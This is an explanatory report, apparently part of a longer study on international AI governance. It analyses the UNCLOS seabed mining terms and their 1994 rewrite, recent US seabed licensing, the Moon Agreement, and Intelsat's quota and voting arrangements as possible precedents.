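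A mining company could estimate its payments under the treaty, but the text was much less exact about who would receive the money. The Authority would first cover its administrative expenses. It could then share the remainder among states, use it to finance the Enterprise or compensate developing countries whose mineral exports had suffered. Part XI required equitable sharing that took account of the needs of developing states, but it included no formula, so governments could not estimate their receipts. The Council would have to recommend a formula by consensus, and the Assembly would have to approve it.

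### The nickel ceiling

Article 151 limited how much nickel could come from the seabed during an interim period. The period would begin five years before the first commercial production and last up to 25 years, so it could cover the first 20 years of mining. It would end sooner if the Review Conference finished its work, or if producing and consuming countries reached a commodity agreement to replace the ceiling. Before starting production, a miner had to apply for authorisation and state how much nickel it planned to recover each year. The Authority had to approve the application unless the planned output would push the total authorised above the ceiling in any year of the interim period.

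The calculation started from a trend line for world nickel consumption, fitted to the most recent 15 years of data. A trend line smooths out booms and slumps, so one unusual year could not greatly change the result. The ceiling for a given year was the sum of two amounts:

- all the growth in trend consumption over the five years before mining began
- 60 per cent of the growth in trend consumption from then until the year in question.

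Suppose trend consumption is 1,000,000 tonnes in the year before the interim period and grows by 3 per cent a year. Five years later, in the last year before mining, it reaches 1,159,274 tonnes. The first part of the ceiling is that increase of 159,274 tonnes. By the fifth year of mining, trend consumption has risen by another 184,642 tonnes to 1,343,916. Sixty per cent of that increase is 110,785 tonnes, so the ceiling is 270,059 tonnes, or about a fifth of world consumption.

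| Year of mining | Trend consumption (tonnes) | Ceiling (tonnes) | Ceiling as share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,194,052 | 180,141 | 15% |
| Fifth | 1,343,916 | 270,059 | 20% |
| Tenth | 1,557,967 | 398,490 | 26% |
| Twentieth | 2,093,778 | 719,976 | 34% |

The Authority had to reserve 38,000 tonnes of the ceiling for the Enterprise's initial production. In the fifth year of the example, this would leave about 232,000 tonnes for everyone else. No single mining plan could exceed 46,500 tonnes a year, so the remainder would be enough for almost five mines of the largest permitted size, compared with only three in the first year. If applications exceeded the available tonnage, the Authority would favour applicants that seemed most likely to perform well, would bring it income sooner or had already invested the most. Those it turned down would have priority in later rounds.

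Slow growth in consumption would have made this formula very restrictive, so Article 151 included a growth floor. If the trend rose by less than 3 per cent a year, the Authority would calculate the ceiling as though it rose by 3 per cent, starting from the first of the 15 years of data. But the ceiling could never exceed the actual growth in trend consumption since the year before the interim period. With growth of 1 per cent in the example, the basic formula would allow about 83,000 tonnes in the fifth year of mining. The floor would raise this to about 105,000 tonnes, the full growth over the ten years. If consumption did not grow, the ceiling would be zero and the Authority could not authorise any production.

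### Whom the ceiling protected

The production ceiling protected mines on land from unlimited seabed competition. Part XI stated the aim as protecting developing countries from a fall in the price or volume of their mineral exports. In August 1981 the negotiators asked for a study of the effect on those countries, with special reference to Article 151, according to a United Nations document from the conference records. But a limit on seabed nickel supports the price for every producer, so Canada, a rich country and one of the world's largest nickel producers, also stood to benefit.

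The protection was weaker than it looks, particularly in the early years. Suppose that land-based mines supply all the nickel in the example until seabed mining begins, and that seabed miners then use their whole allowance. Sales from land would fall by about 13 per cent in a single year, from 1,159,274 tonnes to 1,013,911, and would not return to their earlier level until the tenth year of mining. They would fall because the ceiling allowed seabed miners to supply all the growth in demand from the five years before they started, including demand that land-based mines had already expanded to meet. In practice, new mines would probably have taken several years to reach full output, so the fall would have been more gradual.

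Exporters of other metals had less protection, because the ceiling was set in nickel. Miners could also sell the copper, cobalt and manganese that came up in the same nodules, up to the amounts that would accompany their maximum nickel output. Pardo had cited Mero's calculation that an operation that supplied all the nickel the United States used would produce twice the cobalt and three times the manganese the country used. If world demand had similar proportions, seabed mines that supplied a fifth of the world's nickel would also supply two-fifths of its cobalt. The treaty provided for compensation or other help in adjusting for developing countries that suffered serious losses, but the Assembly still had to design the scheme and find the money.

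The ceiling also worked against the treaty's other aims. Part XI called for developing the seabed's resources and increasing the supply of metals to consumers, but the ceiling restricted output to protect other producers' sales. A limit on AI training, by contrast, would mainly be a safety measure. Importing countries would pay more for nickel under the ceiling. The Authority's income would depend on how much the miners sold, so it would have less to distribute if the ceiling kept profitable mines from opening. Developing countries therefore had conflicting interests. Cuba, which exported nickel, had reason to want a low ceiling, while a country with no mines would have gained more from a higher one.

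## Why did industrial states refuse the seabed terms, and what did rewriting them achieve?

The United States refused the 1982 seabed terms because it expected to supply much of the money and technology without gaining enough control over decisions. Other industrial states shared many of its concerns. In 1994 governments rewrote nearly every term the United States had objected to, and most industrial states then joined. The United States stayed out, and by late 2026 it was considering applications to mine the international seabed under its own law.

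### The American objections

After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, his administration reassigned most of the American negotiators and spent a year reviewing the draft treaty. On 29 January 1982, he accepted most of the draft but set six objectives for changing the mining terms (Reagan Library, 1982). His special representative, James Malone, explained them to a congressional committee the following month. *Why Did the United States Reject the Convention?* reproduces his testimony.

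Malone singled out technology transfer, which would have meant selling to a competitor, as a problem that needed a complete solution. He said Congress regarded invention as one of the country's greatest assets, and that many Americans would reject a treaty requiring its "forced sale".

He also saw a "protectionist bias" in the production ceiling, which would restrict supplies to a country that consumed a lot of metal. Nobody was close to opening a mine, so the ceiling was a distant threat. The more immediate problem was that a company could spend years developing a site without knowing whether it would get a share of the tonnage.

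Malone complained that qualified American firms had no assurance of a contract. This was overstated, at least for the final text, which made a recommended plan very hard to reject. But a contract would have been of little use without a production authorisation.

Malone wanted states with major economic interests to be able to block decisions that harmed them. If all 36 Council members voted, ten could defeat a proposal that needed a three-quarters majority, and thirteen could defeat one that needed two-thirds. The large consumers and investors held only eight seats between them, so they would have needed allies. In the Assembly, the United States would have had one vote among more than 150.

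The draft also let two-thirds of the member states at the Review Conference adopt amendments that would bind all of them. The final text raised the threshold to three-quarters, but the United States could still have been bound by terms its Senate had never approved. It could have left the treaty in protest, but Malone considered that an unacceptable choice for a country whose companies had already invested heavily.

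The United States would have been the largest lender to the Enterprise, so it would have financed a rival to its own companies. Malone feared that the Enterprise's privileges would make independent mining uncompetitive, push companies into joint ventures and perhaps give the Enterprise a monopoly. He also objected to national liberation movements receiving a share of the income.

### The developing states' case

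Developing states saw the mining terms as one side of a bargain. According to Multinational Monitor (1981), industrial states gained navigation rights through straits such as Gibraltar and Hormuz, which mattered to the US Navy. In return, the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, gained a share in exploiting the seabed. American negotiators had accepted as early as 1970 that seabed mining should benefit the poorest peoples. In the developing states' view, Reagan wanted to keep the navigation rights and renegotiate the mining terms.

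The duties to lend money and sell technology were also meant to give the Enterprise the means to mine. Developing states had accepted reserved sites in place of their demand that the Authority do all the mining, but those sites were worth little to an Enterprise with no capital or equipment. In a United Nations record of the negotiations, one speaker argued that industrial countries bore the basic responsibility for getting the Enterprise started, and that doing so was in their own fundamental interest.

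The power to amend the system gave developing states some protection if the Enterprise still failed. The negotiators had even considered a moratorium if the Review Conference could not agree. This would have alarmed mining companies, because many mines would not yet have recovered their costs when the conference met.

### The vote and the national mining laws

In the spring of 1982 the other governments made two large concessions. They gave the United States a virtually guaranteed seat on the Council and passed a resolution that protected companies' existing investments and promised them access to nodules. This did not satisfy Reagan, and on 30 April the American delegation insisted on a vote. The conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. The abstainers included several Western European states and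 the Soviet bloc, which thought the United States had received too much.

Reagan announced on 9 July that he would not sign the treaty. He noted that the states that had voted against it or abstained produced more than 60 per cent of the world's output and paid more than 60 per cent of contributions to the United Nations (Reagan Library, 1982). The treaty therefore had enough votes for adoption but lacked the support of the states that provided most of the UN's funding. On 10 December, 119 states signed it. Most industrial states eventually signed but put off ratification, the step that would bind them. By September 1984 only ten states had ratified, out of the 60 required.

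The objectors also had national laws to fall back on. The United States passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 as a temporary measure while the negotiations continued. It let American companies apply to their government for the right to explore and mine in international waters. Britain, France and West Germany passed similar laws, under which the four states could recognise one another's licences. A company could then expect protection from rival claims by companies in those countries, but not from claims by anyone else.

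The Group of 77 had contested such laws from the start. UN records from 1982 include an objection that the resolution protecting early investors would legitimise national laws the conference had already declared illegal. The objection was reasonable, but rejecting the resolution would have made the treaty even less attractive to the states with the technology. The developing states wanted to make staying out of the treaty less attractive to the objecting industrial states and joining it more attractive, but the second aim required them to recognise claims that undermined the first.

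### The 1994 rewrite

The UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal talks in 1990 to bring in the industrial states. The talks became urgent in November 1993, when the sixtieth ratification meant the treaty would take effect a year later with the 1982 mining terms intact. Most members would have been developing states, which would have had to pay for the Authority and the Enterprise without the richest contributors. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement by 121 votes to none. The Congressional Research Service (2002) lists the seven abstainers as Colombia, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Russia, Thailand and Venezuela.

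The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) left the text of the 1982 treaty in place but ended the legal effect of many Part XI provisions. The two texts count as a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails where they conflict. Any state that ratified the treaty after the Agreement was adopted also accepted the new terms.

| 1982 term | Main provisions disapplied | Replacement |
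|---|---|---|
| Mandatory technology transfer | Annex III, article 5 | Purchase on the open market or joint ventures, with help from governments if these fail |
| Production ceiling | Article 151, paragraphs 1–7 and 9; Annex III, article 7 | No ceiling; international trade rules limit subsidies |
| Council voting | Article 161, paragraphs 1, 8(b) and 8(c) | Groups of states, each with the power to block decisions |
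| Amendment by the Review Conference | Article 155, paragraphs 1, 3 and 4 | Ordinary amendment procedure, which goes through the Council |
| State funding of the Enterprise's first mine | Annex IV, article 11, paragraph 3 | No duty to pay for any of its mines |
| Fixed schedule of charges | Annex III, article 13, paragraphs 3–10 | Rates in the range that mines on land pay |

The new voting rules divided the Council into four chambers: the four large consumers, the four large investors, the four large exporters, and the developing states in the remaining seats. If consensus fails, a substantive decision normally needs a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any chamber can block it. Oxman (1994), in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, expected industrial states to control the consumer and investor chambers. Three of them in either chamber could now block a decision that previously took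 at least ten votes to defeat.

Mining applications became even harder to refuse. Once the technical commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If all four investors vote, two of them can save a plan by opposing its rejection. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

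The United States also received a guaranteed seat among the consumers on the Council, though the text identifies it only as the largest economy on the date the treaty took effect. That seat gave it a veto over amendments to the mining terms as well, since the Council must propose them by consensus. A new Finance Committee, which includes the five largest contributors, must agree by consensus before the Authority can make financial decisions.

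The rewritten terms kept the Enterprise but took away its capital. The Authority's secretariat performs its functions, which for now are mostly studying markets and data. The Enterprise must follow the same rules as other contractors, and its first mines must be joint ventures. It can operate independently only after the Council finds that these ventures make commercial sense and issues a directive.

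Even the Enterprise's claim to the reserved sites became weaker. The 1982 terms required companies to give up half of what they found in exchange for access, and the 1994 terms gave them a way to get it back. The company that surveyed a site has the first right to become the Enterprise's partner there. If the Enterprise does not apply to use the site within 15 years of the site being reserved or of the Enterprise becoming independent, whichever is later, that company can apply to mine it after offering the Enterprise a place in the venture.

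Developing states with mines on land gave up a limit on competition from seabed mines in return for a promise of help. The Authority must create a fund for those that suffer serious losses, but only contractors' payments and voluntary contributions can finance it. Trade rules against subsidies give these states some protection from unfair competition, but none from seabed mines that can produce more cheaply without subsidies.

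Like the Montreal Protocol, the agreement also had a participation clause, under which it could take effect only after 40 states had accepted it. These had to include seven states with early investments in seabed mining, at least five of them developed countries. This assured each industrial state that it would not join alone.

### Who joined and who did not

The rewrite won over most of the industrial states it was meant to attract. Oxman counted more than fifty signatures within months, including virtually all industrial states. The treaty now has 172 parties, all of which belong to the Authority. The mining terms were not the only reason to join, because parties also gain rights over navigation, fishing and the continental shelf. But those rights had been on offer since 1982, and most industrial states ratified only after the mining terms changed.

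The United States signed the new agreement, and President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate in October 1994. A decade later, a Senate committee reported in *Senate Executive Report 108-10* that the changes had met American objections. The full Senate has never approved the treaty. Opponents have rejected the committee's conclusion, as Groves (2007) does in *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

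Other governments gave up most of their redistributive terms, but the United States, the state they had most wanted to satisfy, has not ratified. They had negotiated with presidents, who could not secure the two-thirds Senate majority needed for ratification. The concessions did not depend on US ratification and took effect once enough other states had accepted them. A future AI body could run into the same problem if it offered concessions to a leading state before that state's legislature had committed itself.

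Critics of the rewrite say it removed the part of the regime that would have reduced inequality. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, describe an Enterprise that depends on joint ventures and other companies' technology, and that is now more of a cost to the Authority than a source of benefits for poorer states. The criticism fairly describes the text. The rewrite kept common heritage, the reserved sites and the duty to share income, but removed the Enterprise's guaranteed means of becoming a miner.

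### Why nobody mined

It is harder to say what the 1982 terms would have delivered, because no company has mined the deep seabed commercially under any rules. Reagan conceded in July 1982 that demand and markets did not justify commercial mining and that it was unclear when they would. The 1994 agreement also refers to the industry's "prolonged delay".

American law provides a rough test of whether the treaty's terms prevented mining. In 1984 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the 1980 act, issued four exploration licences. The holders did not have to sell technology to the Enterprise, give up half their sites or stay under a limit on nickel production, but none of them opened a mine. They gave up two licences in the 1990s, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin holds the other two.

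The test is imperfect, since a bank might hesitate to finance a mine on a site most of the world regarded as common property. But removing the disputed terms in 1994 did not lead to a mine either. The terms explain why industrial states refused to ratify, but low metal prices and high costs better explain the lack of mining, at least until the 1990s. Weak markets may also have made the rewrite easier, because developing states were giving up income that nobody expected soon and industrial states lost little by waiting for a better offer.

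The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, and 31 remain in force. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that no company has applied to it for permission to mine. Unfinished rules are now a further obstacle. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause of the 1994 agreement that gives the Council two years to complete its mining regulations, after which it must consider applications without them. The deadline passed, and the regulations were still under negotiation in October 2026. Forty-six countries want to hold back the industry, mainly because mining could damage the marine environment.

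### How much there would be to share

The Authority also needs rules for distributing the money. Legal scholars Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn argue in *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* that the Authority cannot lawfully approve mining until its Assembly has adopted these rules. Its Finance Committee released a first draft framework only in 2024, and the rules were still at an early stage in December 2025.

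The committee has considered two approaches. One would pay states directly under a formula. A 2022 study for the Authority examined shares based on population and national income, and the economist Dale Squires proposed weights that favour poorer and more vulnerable states in a 2025 report. The other would put the money into a Common Heritage Fund for research, training and similar programmes. In July 2025 the Council asked the secretariat to develop the fund further, while several countries wanted to keep discussing direct payments.

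Under either approach, states are paid last, after the Authority's own expenses, the Enterprise and compensation for mining countries, with no guaranteed minimum.

Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet estimated what states would receive under Squires's formula. Both favour a moratorium, and Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned their work. They assumed that three mines would open by 2028 and three more by 2031, and that each would pay a royalty of 2 per cent for five years and 6 per cent afterwards. They deducted $13 million a year for administration and a quarter of the royalties for compensation.

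| Annual amounts, in 2018 dollars | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales by all mines | $5.55 billion | $12.6 billion | $16.05 billion |
| Royalties to the Authority | $111 million | $504 million | $963 million |
| Left for member states | $70 million | $365 million | $709 million |
| Average African state | $344,000 | $1.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |
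| Brazil | $2.3 million | $12.2 million | $23.6 million |

Zambia would receive $281,000 a year at first, or about 0.001 per cent of its GDP, rising to 0.014 per cent from 2036. The Marshall Islands would start with $11,000 a year, compared with the roughly $31 million it earns from tuna fishing fees. The six mines are hypothetical, and the first is very unlikely to open on the assumed schedule, but a later start would only delay the payments. The paper also emphasises that companies would keep 94 to 98 per cent of the revenue. That comparison is less informative because the companies would have to pay for the mines, ships and processing out of their share.

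The payments would be small even under something like the 1982 charges. Suppose the Authority charged 12 per cent, the highest rate in the old royalty-only option, and the same six mines still opened. After the same deductions, it would have about $1.43 billion a year to share from 2036. Zambia would get $5.7 million, still less than 0.03 per cent of its GDP. A profit share might have raised more from a very successful mine. But six mines would not earn enough to change the finances of most of the Authority's members, so developing states probably lost less from the rewrite in royalties than in access to technology and a working Enterprise.

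### American applications since 2025

The 1980 act was meant to last only until the United States joined a treaty, but it remains in force. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered NOAA to speed up its reviews of seabed mining in international waters. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon applied for two exploration licences and a commercial recovery permit, which would allow it to mine.

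In January 2026 NOAA began to accept a single application for both a licence and a permit. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the subsidiary filed one the next day and enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Part of that area overlaps sites for which the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold contracts from the Authority, so the same corporate group has claims under both systems.

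NOAA has also certified one of the company's exploration applications, meaning it judged the applicant qualified and its plans sufficient. Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026. They argue that the agency withheld documents the public was entitled to review, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs.

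Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that a decision on the combined application is due by mid-December 2026. Despite the headline, that decision concerns certification. An environmental review and another round of public comments would follow, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). NOAA had issued no commercial permit by the end of November. The Metals Company expects the process to finish in the first quarter of 2027.

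At least seven companies have filed about a dozen applications since April 2025. Alberts and Alegría calculated that American claims and applications cover about half as much seabed as the Authority's contracts in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main nodule field in the Pacific. Some of these claims and applications overlap with sites the Authority reserves for developing countries. If NOAA grants permits there, it will weaken one of the few redistributive terms that survived the 1994 rewrite.

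NOAA holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, open to any state that shows reasonable regard for the interests of others. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this, and companies that rely on an American permit could face lawsuits at home and under other countries' laws. Mining under an American permit is therefore still risky for a company, but it has become much more attractive since 2025. The 1994 concessions did not remove this alternative, and the Authority has had to defend its terms against it.

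### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1979, applied the common heritage principle to the Moon and its natural resources. Its parties agreed to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of those resources when exploitation was about to become feasible. The regime would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for states that had contributed to exploration. Fewer than twenty states have joined. The United States, Russia and China have not, and France and India signed but never ratified. In 2015 the United States passed a law recognising its citizens' ownership of resources they extract in space, much as its 1980 act had authorised mining at sea.

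The Moon Agreement has no production ceiling, no forced sale of technology and no Enterprise, so removing those terms is evidently not enough to bring in leading states. States that join it accept the common heritage principle now and negotiate the terms later. By 1994, industrial states knew what common heritage would require of them at sea, and they had a veto over most changes. They also gained navigation rights from the wider treaty, whereas spacefaring states stood to gain little from the Moon Agreement that they did not already have.

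## How did Intelsat persuade both the leader and the followers to join?

The United States stayed out of the seabed regime and the Moon Agreement, but in 1964 it helped found Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, to develop a technology in which it already led. Intelsat owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites until its privatisation in 2001. Its members shared the cost and hired companies to build the satellites. The United States accepted the arrangement because it kept control in the early years, when the most important technical choices arose. The other founders accepted it because they could not build a rival, and because the first agreement required everyone to negotiate a second.

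### Why the United States wanted partners

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the American decision to the space race. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Two days later President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the race. He accepted their two main suggestions, a moon landing and a global satellite communications system. The satellite system promised a quicker victory, because the United States had launched the first communications satellite in 1958 and the Soviet Union did not launch one until 1965.

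The US government also wanted the system to reach developing countries, hoping to spread American culture there, keep them from turning communist and draw them away from their former colonial rulers.

AT&T carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States. In 1960 it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, that it wanted to build a satellite system itself. Its satellites would have flown at medium altitude and moved across the sky, so the system would have needed many of them, along with expensive ground stations to track them. Calls between the United States and Europe could pay for that, but calls to poorer countries probably could not. A satellite in a much higher, geostationary orbit stays above the same point on the equator, so the ground stations can be simpler. The American military also preferred geostationary satellites, because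 they might make the stations portable. But AT&T's technology was more mature and would probably have linked the United States and Europe sooner.

In August 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone companies and the general public each took half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT's first share sale, in June 1964, raised $200 million, which was as much as the negotiators estimated the system's whole first phase would cost. The United States therefore did not need its partners' money, but it did need foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory and to help reserve radio frequencies for satellites in an international body where each state had one vote.

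European governments considered threatening to build their own system, but they lacked the technology and had no launcher until 1979. They negotiated as a bloc instead. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. It kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand equal votes. The agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964, only two years after Congress had acted.

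### Quotas and votes under the 1964 agreement

Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American quota because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. States that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink proportionally as they joined.

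Forethought puts the American quota at 60.1 per cent and says it could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Those figures are inconsistent, because the maximum reduction of 17 per cent would take 60.1 down to 49.9. The treaty's annex, printed in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the quota as 61.0 per cent. With that figure, the 19 founders' quotas add up to exactly 100 per cent, and the American minimum is 50.6 per cent.

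| | Starting quota | Share of the first $200 million | Quota if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | $122 million | 50.6% |
| Fifteen European states | 30.5% | $61 million | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | $17 million | 7.1% |
| Newcomers | – | – | 17.0% |

The correction matters because ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority of votes. The other members together could have outvoted the United States if it had held 49.9 per cent rather than 50.6 per cent.

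Fourteen kinds of major decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches, needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held. The United States held 61 per cent at the start, so these decisions needed 73.5 per cent. It could veto them, because the other members could not reach the threshold without it unless its quota fell to 43.75 per cent. But it also needed allies to pass them, and Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5 of the extra 12.5 points, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. Britain, France and West Germany together held 20.6 points, which was too few to block a decision, but a united Europe could block one.

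If 60 days passed without agreement, the extra votes required for decisions on the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches fell from 12.5 to 8.5. This exception applied only to the work needed for the first satellites and basic global coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 votes, so Europe could delay the first system, but the United States could then go ahead with those three countries' support alone.

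Newcomers weakened Europe's position as well as America's. If they had taken their full 17 per cent, the United States could have got the 12.5 points it needed from other members without any other founder's support. The philosopher William MacAskill has since adapted Intelsat's voting rules for a proposed AI body.

Unlike the 1982 seabed terms, Intelsat's rules gave the United States votes in proportion to what it paid.

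### Returns, inventions and contracts

Intelsat charged for the use of its satellites. The charges had to cover running costs, repay the members' investment and compensate them for the use of their capital. Members paid these charges as customers and, as investors, received the repayment and compensation in proportion to their quotas.

Suppose the charges bring in $50 million in a year, with $20 million covering running costs and $30 million going back to investors. A member with a 2 per cent quota receives $600,000. If it accounts for 2 per cent of the use, it pays $1 million in charges, for a net cost of $400,000. At 4 per cent of the use, its net cost is $1.4 million, and at 1 per cent it makes $100,000. Members whose traffic grew faster than forecast therefore paid a return to those whose traffic lagged.

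The agreement also limited what a cautious government could lose. No member had to contribute to costs above the first $200 million, although its quota would fall if others paid in its place. Any member could leave on three months' notice after settling its debts and its share of existing contracts.

Contractors normally had to disclose inventions and data that arose from the satellite work members paid for, and members and their companies could use them royalty-free. This right covered only equipment for Intelsat's own satellites and the facilities that controlled them, and it excluded rockets, so it was narrower than the free access to all inventions and data that Forethought describes. A French company could use a new antenna design to bid for Intelsat work, but this right did not let it put the same design in a rival satellite.

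A contractor's older inventions had more protection. Intelsat would try to secure their use on "fair and reasonable terms", but only where members needed them to use the new ones. The seabed treaty used almost the same phrase for its forced sales to the Enterprise, whereas a satellite manufacturer accepted Intelsat's terms in return for a paid development contract.

Intelsat awarded contracts to the bidders that offered the best equipment at the best price. If bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, it would try to spread the work among members roughly in proportion to their quotas. This policy gave European industry less than a guaranteed share would have, and American manufacturers such as Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace supplied satellites to Intelsat for decades. But because of the policy, members did not pay extra to support one another's companies.

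COMSAT had an unusually strong position because it held the American quota, managed the system, chose most of the contractors and was paid for its services. Its pay and any contract above $500,000 needed approval by the larger majority, which gave the other members some protection against a manager that was also the largest owner.

### Why a temporary agreement came first

Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans therefore had reason to put off a permanent agreement until they could bargain from a stronger position, while the United States wanted to settle the design of the first system before AT&T or new transatlantic cables overtook it. A temporary agreement suited both. American negotiators believed they had to make promises about the permanent terms to get control in the meantime.

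Under these promises, the governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The permanent arrangements had to protect existing investments, be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union and let all members help decide general policy. But the temporary agreement would stay in force until a permanent one replaced it, so delay favoured the United States. The members aimed to replace the temporary agreement by 1970 but took three years longer.

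The conference opened in February 1969, and a joint proposal from Japan and Australia helped produce a compromise. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973. It needed acceptance by two-thirds of the existing member states, holding two-thirds of the quotas, according to a note in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the agreement. It probably had less reason to by then, since the system it had wanted already covered the world. A leader whose advantage was growing might be less willing to make such a promise, or to keep it.

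### What changed in 1973

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) moved control away from the United States without adopting equal votes for everything.

| | 1964 terms | 1973 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Fixed quotas based on forecasts | Shares that follow actual use |
| American votes | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | No more than 40% |
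| Major decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some matters after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes and at least four governors, or all but three governors |
| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT under contract until 1979, then a director general |
| Tied bids | Work spread according to quotas | Award that best stimulates worldwide competition |
| Other satellite systems | Aim of a single global system | Consultation, followed by a non-binding recommendation |

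A Board of Governors of about twenty now ran the system, with votes based on investment. If one governor's share of the votes exceeded 40 per cent, the others divided the excess equally. For example, if the United States made 52 per cent of the investment and the board had 24 other governors, each of them would gain half a percentage point. A governor with 1 per cent would rise to 1.5, and one with 10 per cent to 10.5. The cap therefore helped small investors most relative to their investment, while the United States would still pay 52 per cent of the capital.

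Even with 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could keep the others from reaching two-thirds. But it could no longer block a decision alone, because a decision could also pass if all but three of the governors approved it, however many votes they held. To block one, the United States needed three other governors to oppose it too.

The rule on separate systems was also a large concession. The 1964 agreement did not explicitly ban them, but in 1965 the United States prohibited the launch of communications satellites outside Intelsat from its territory. The prohibition was effective because Europe had no launcher. From 1973 a member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the other members, who would consider whether it would interfere with Intelsat's satellites or cause the organisation "significant economic harm", but could only make recommendations. Military systems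 were exempt. France and Germany launched their own Symphonie satellite on an American rocket in 1974.

### What members received

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965. The system reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, though the 1964 agreement had aimed for late 1967. Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, and the Soviet alternative, Intersputnik, remained small.

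The United States got the geostationary system it wanted and a visible success in the space race. Forethought also credits Intelsat with extending American influence in developing countries, citing the many that joined and the worldwide influence of American culture. This evidence doesn't show how much of that influence came from the satellites.

Developing countries joined on terms that others had written. Ceylon, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Sudan were among those that signed by February 1965. They had to share the 17 per cent with every other newcomer, and a state with less than 1.5 per cent could sit on the governing committee only as part of a group. The 1973 agreement gave every state one vote in an Assembly whose main role was to give its views on general policy. The agreement also reserved up to five seats on the board for regional groups of at least five small investors, however little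 they had invested.

The pricing rule probably helped developing countries more than these votes did. From 1973 Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. When competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in developing countries too, where Forethought believes they would otherwise have been much higher. The right to use inventions was worth less to a country with no satellite industry.

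Customers in non-member states paid the same rate. A government could therefore buy the service without joining, but it would get no return on capital, no vote and no right to the inventions.

### Competition and privatisation

Intelsat gradually lost the monopoly that had supported its pricing. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, and the United States followed in 1974. The European organisation Eutelsat launched its first satellite in 1983. A year later President Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat on international routes. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and during the 1990s cables took over much of the ordinary telephone traffic.

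Rich countries now had other suppliers, and with the end of the Cold War the United States had less interest in using satellites to win over poorer countries. In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies. In 2001 its members privatised the rest, transferring the remaining satellites and the business to a new company, Intelsat, Ltd.

The treaty organisation continued under the name ITSO. According to ITSO, it has 149 member states, and none has to pay to belong. It supervises the company to ensure that it keeps three promises: to maintain global coverage, to serve "lifeline" customers that depend on its satellites, and to give all users access without discrimination. These promises were among the conditions of privatisation, and the company accepted them in a contract called the Public Services Agreement.

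### The dispute over the company's public duties

The contract left ITSO dependent on Intelsat, the company it supervised. Intelsat had to fund ITSO, but the contract set no minimum, so the two sides had to negotiate the amount in good faith. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) gives the organisation's side of what followed. Two three-year funding deals covered 2013 to 2019. After that, Intelsat decided for itself how much to pay, and paid less than the budget the member states had approved. It also disputed how much information it owed ITSO, which needed the information to judge whether the company was keeping its promises.

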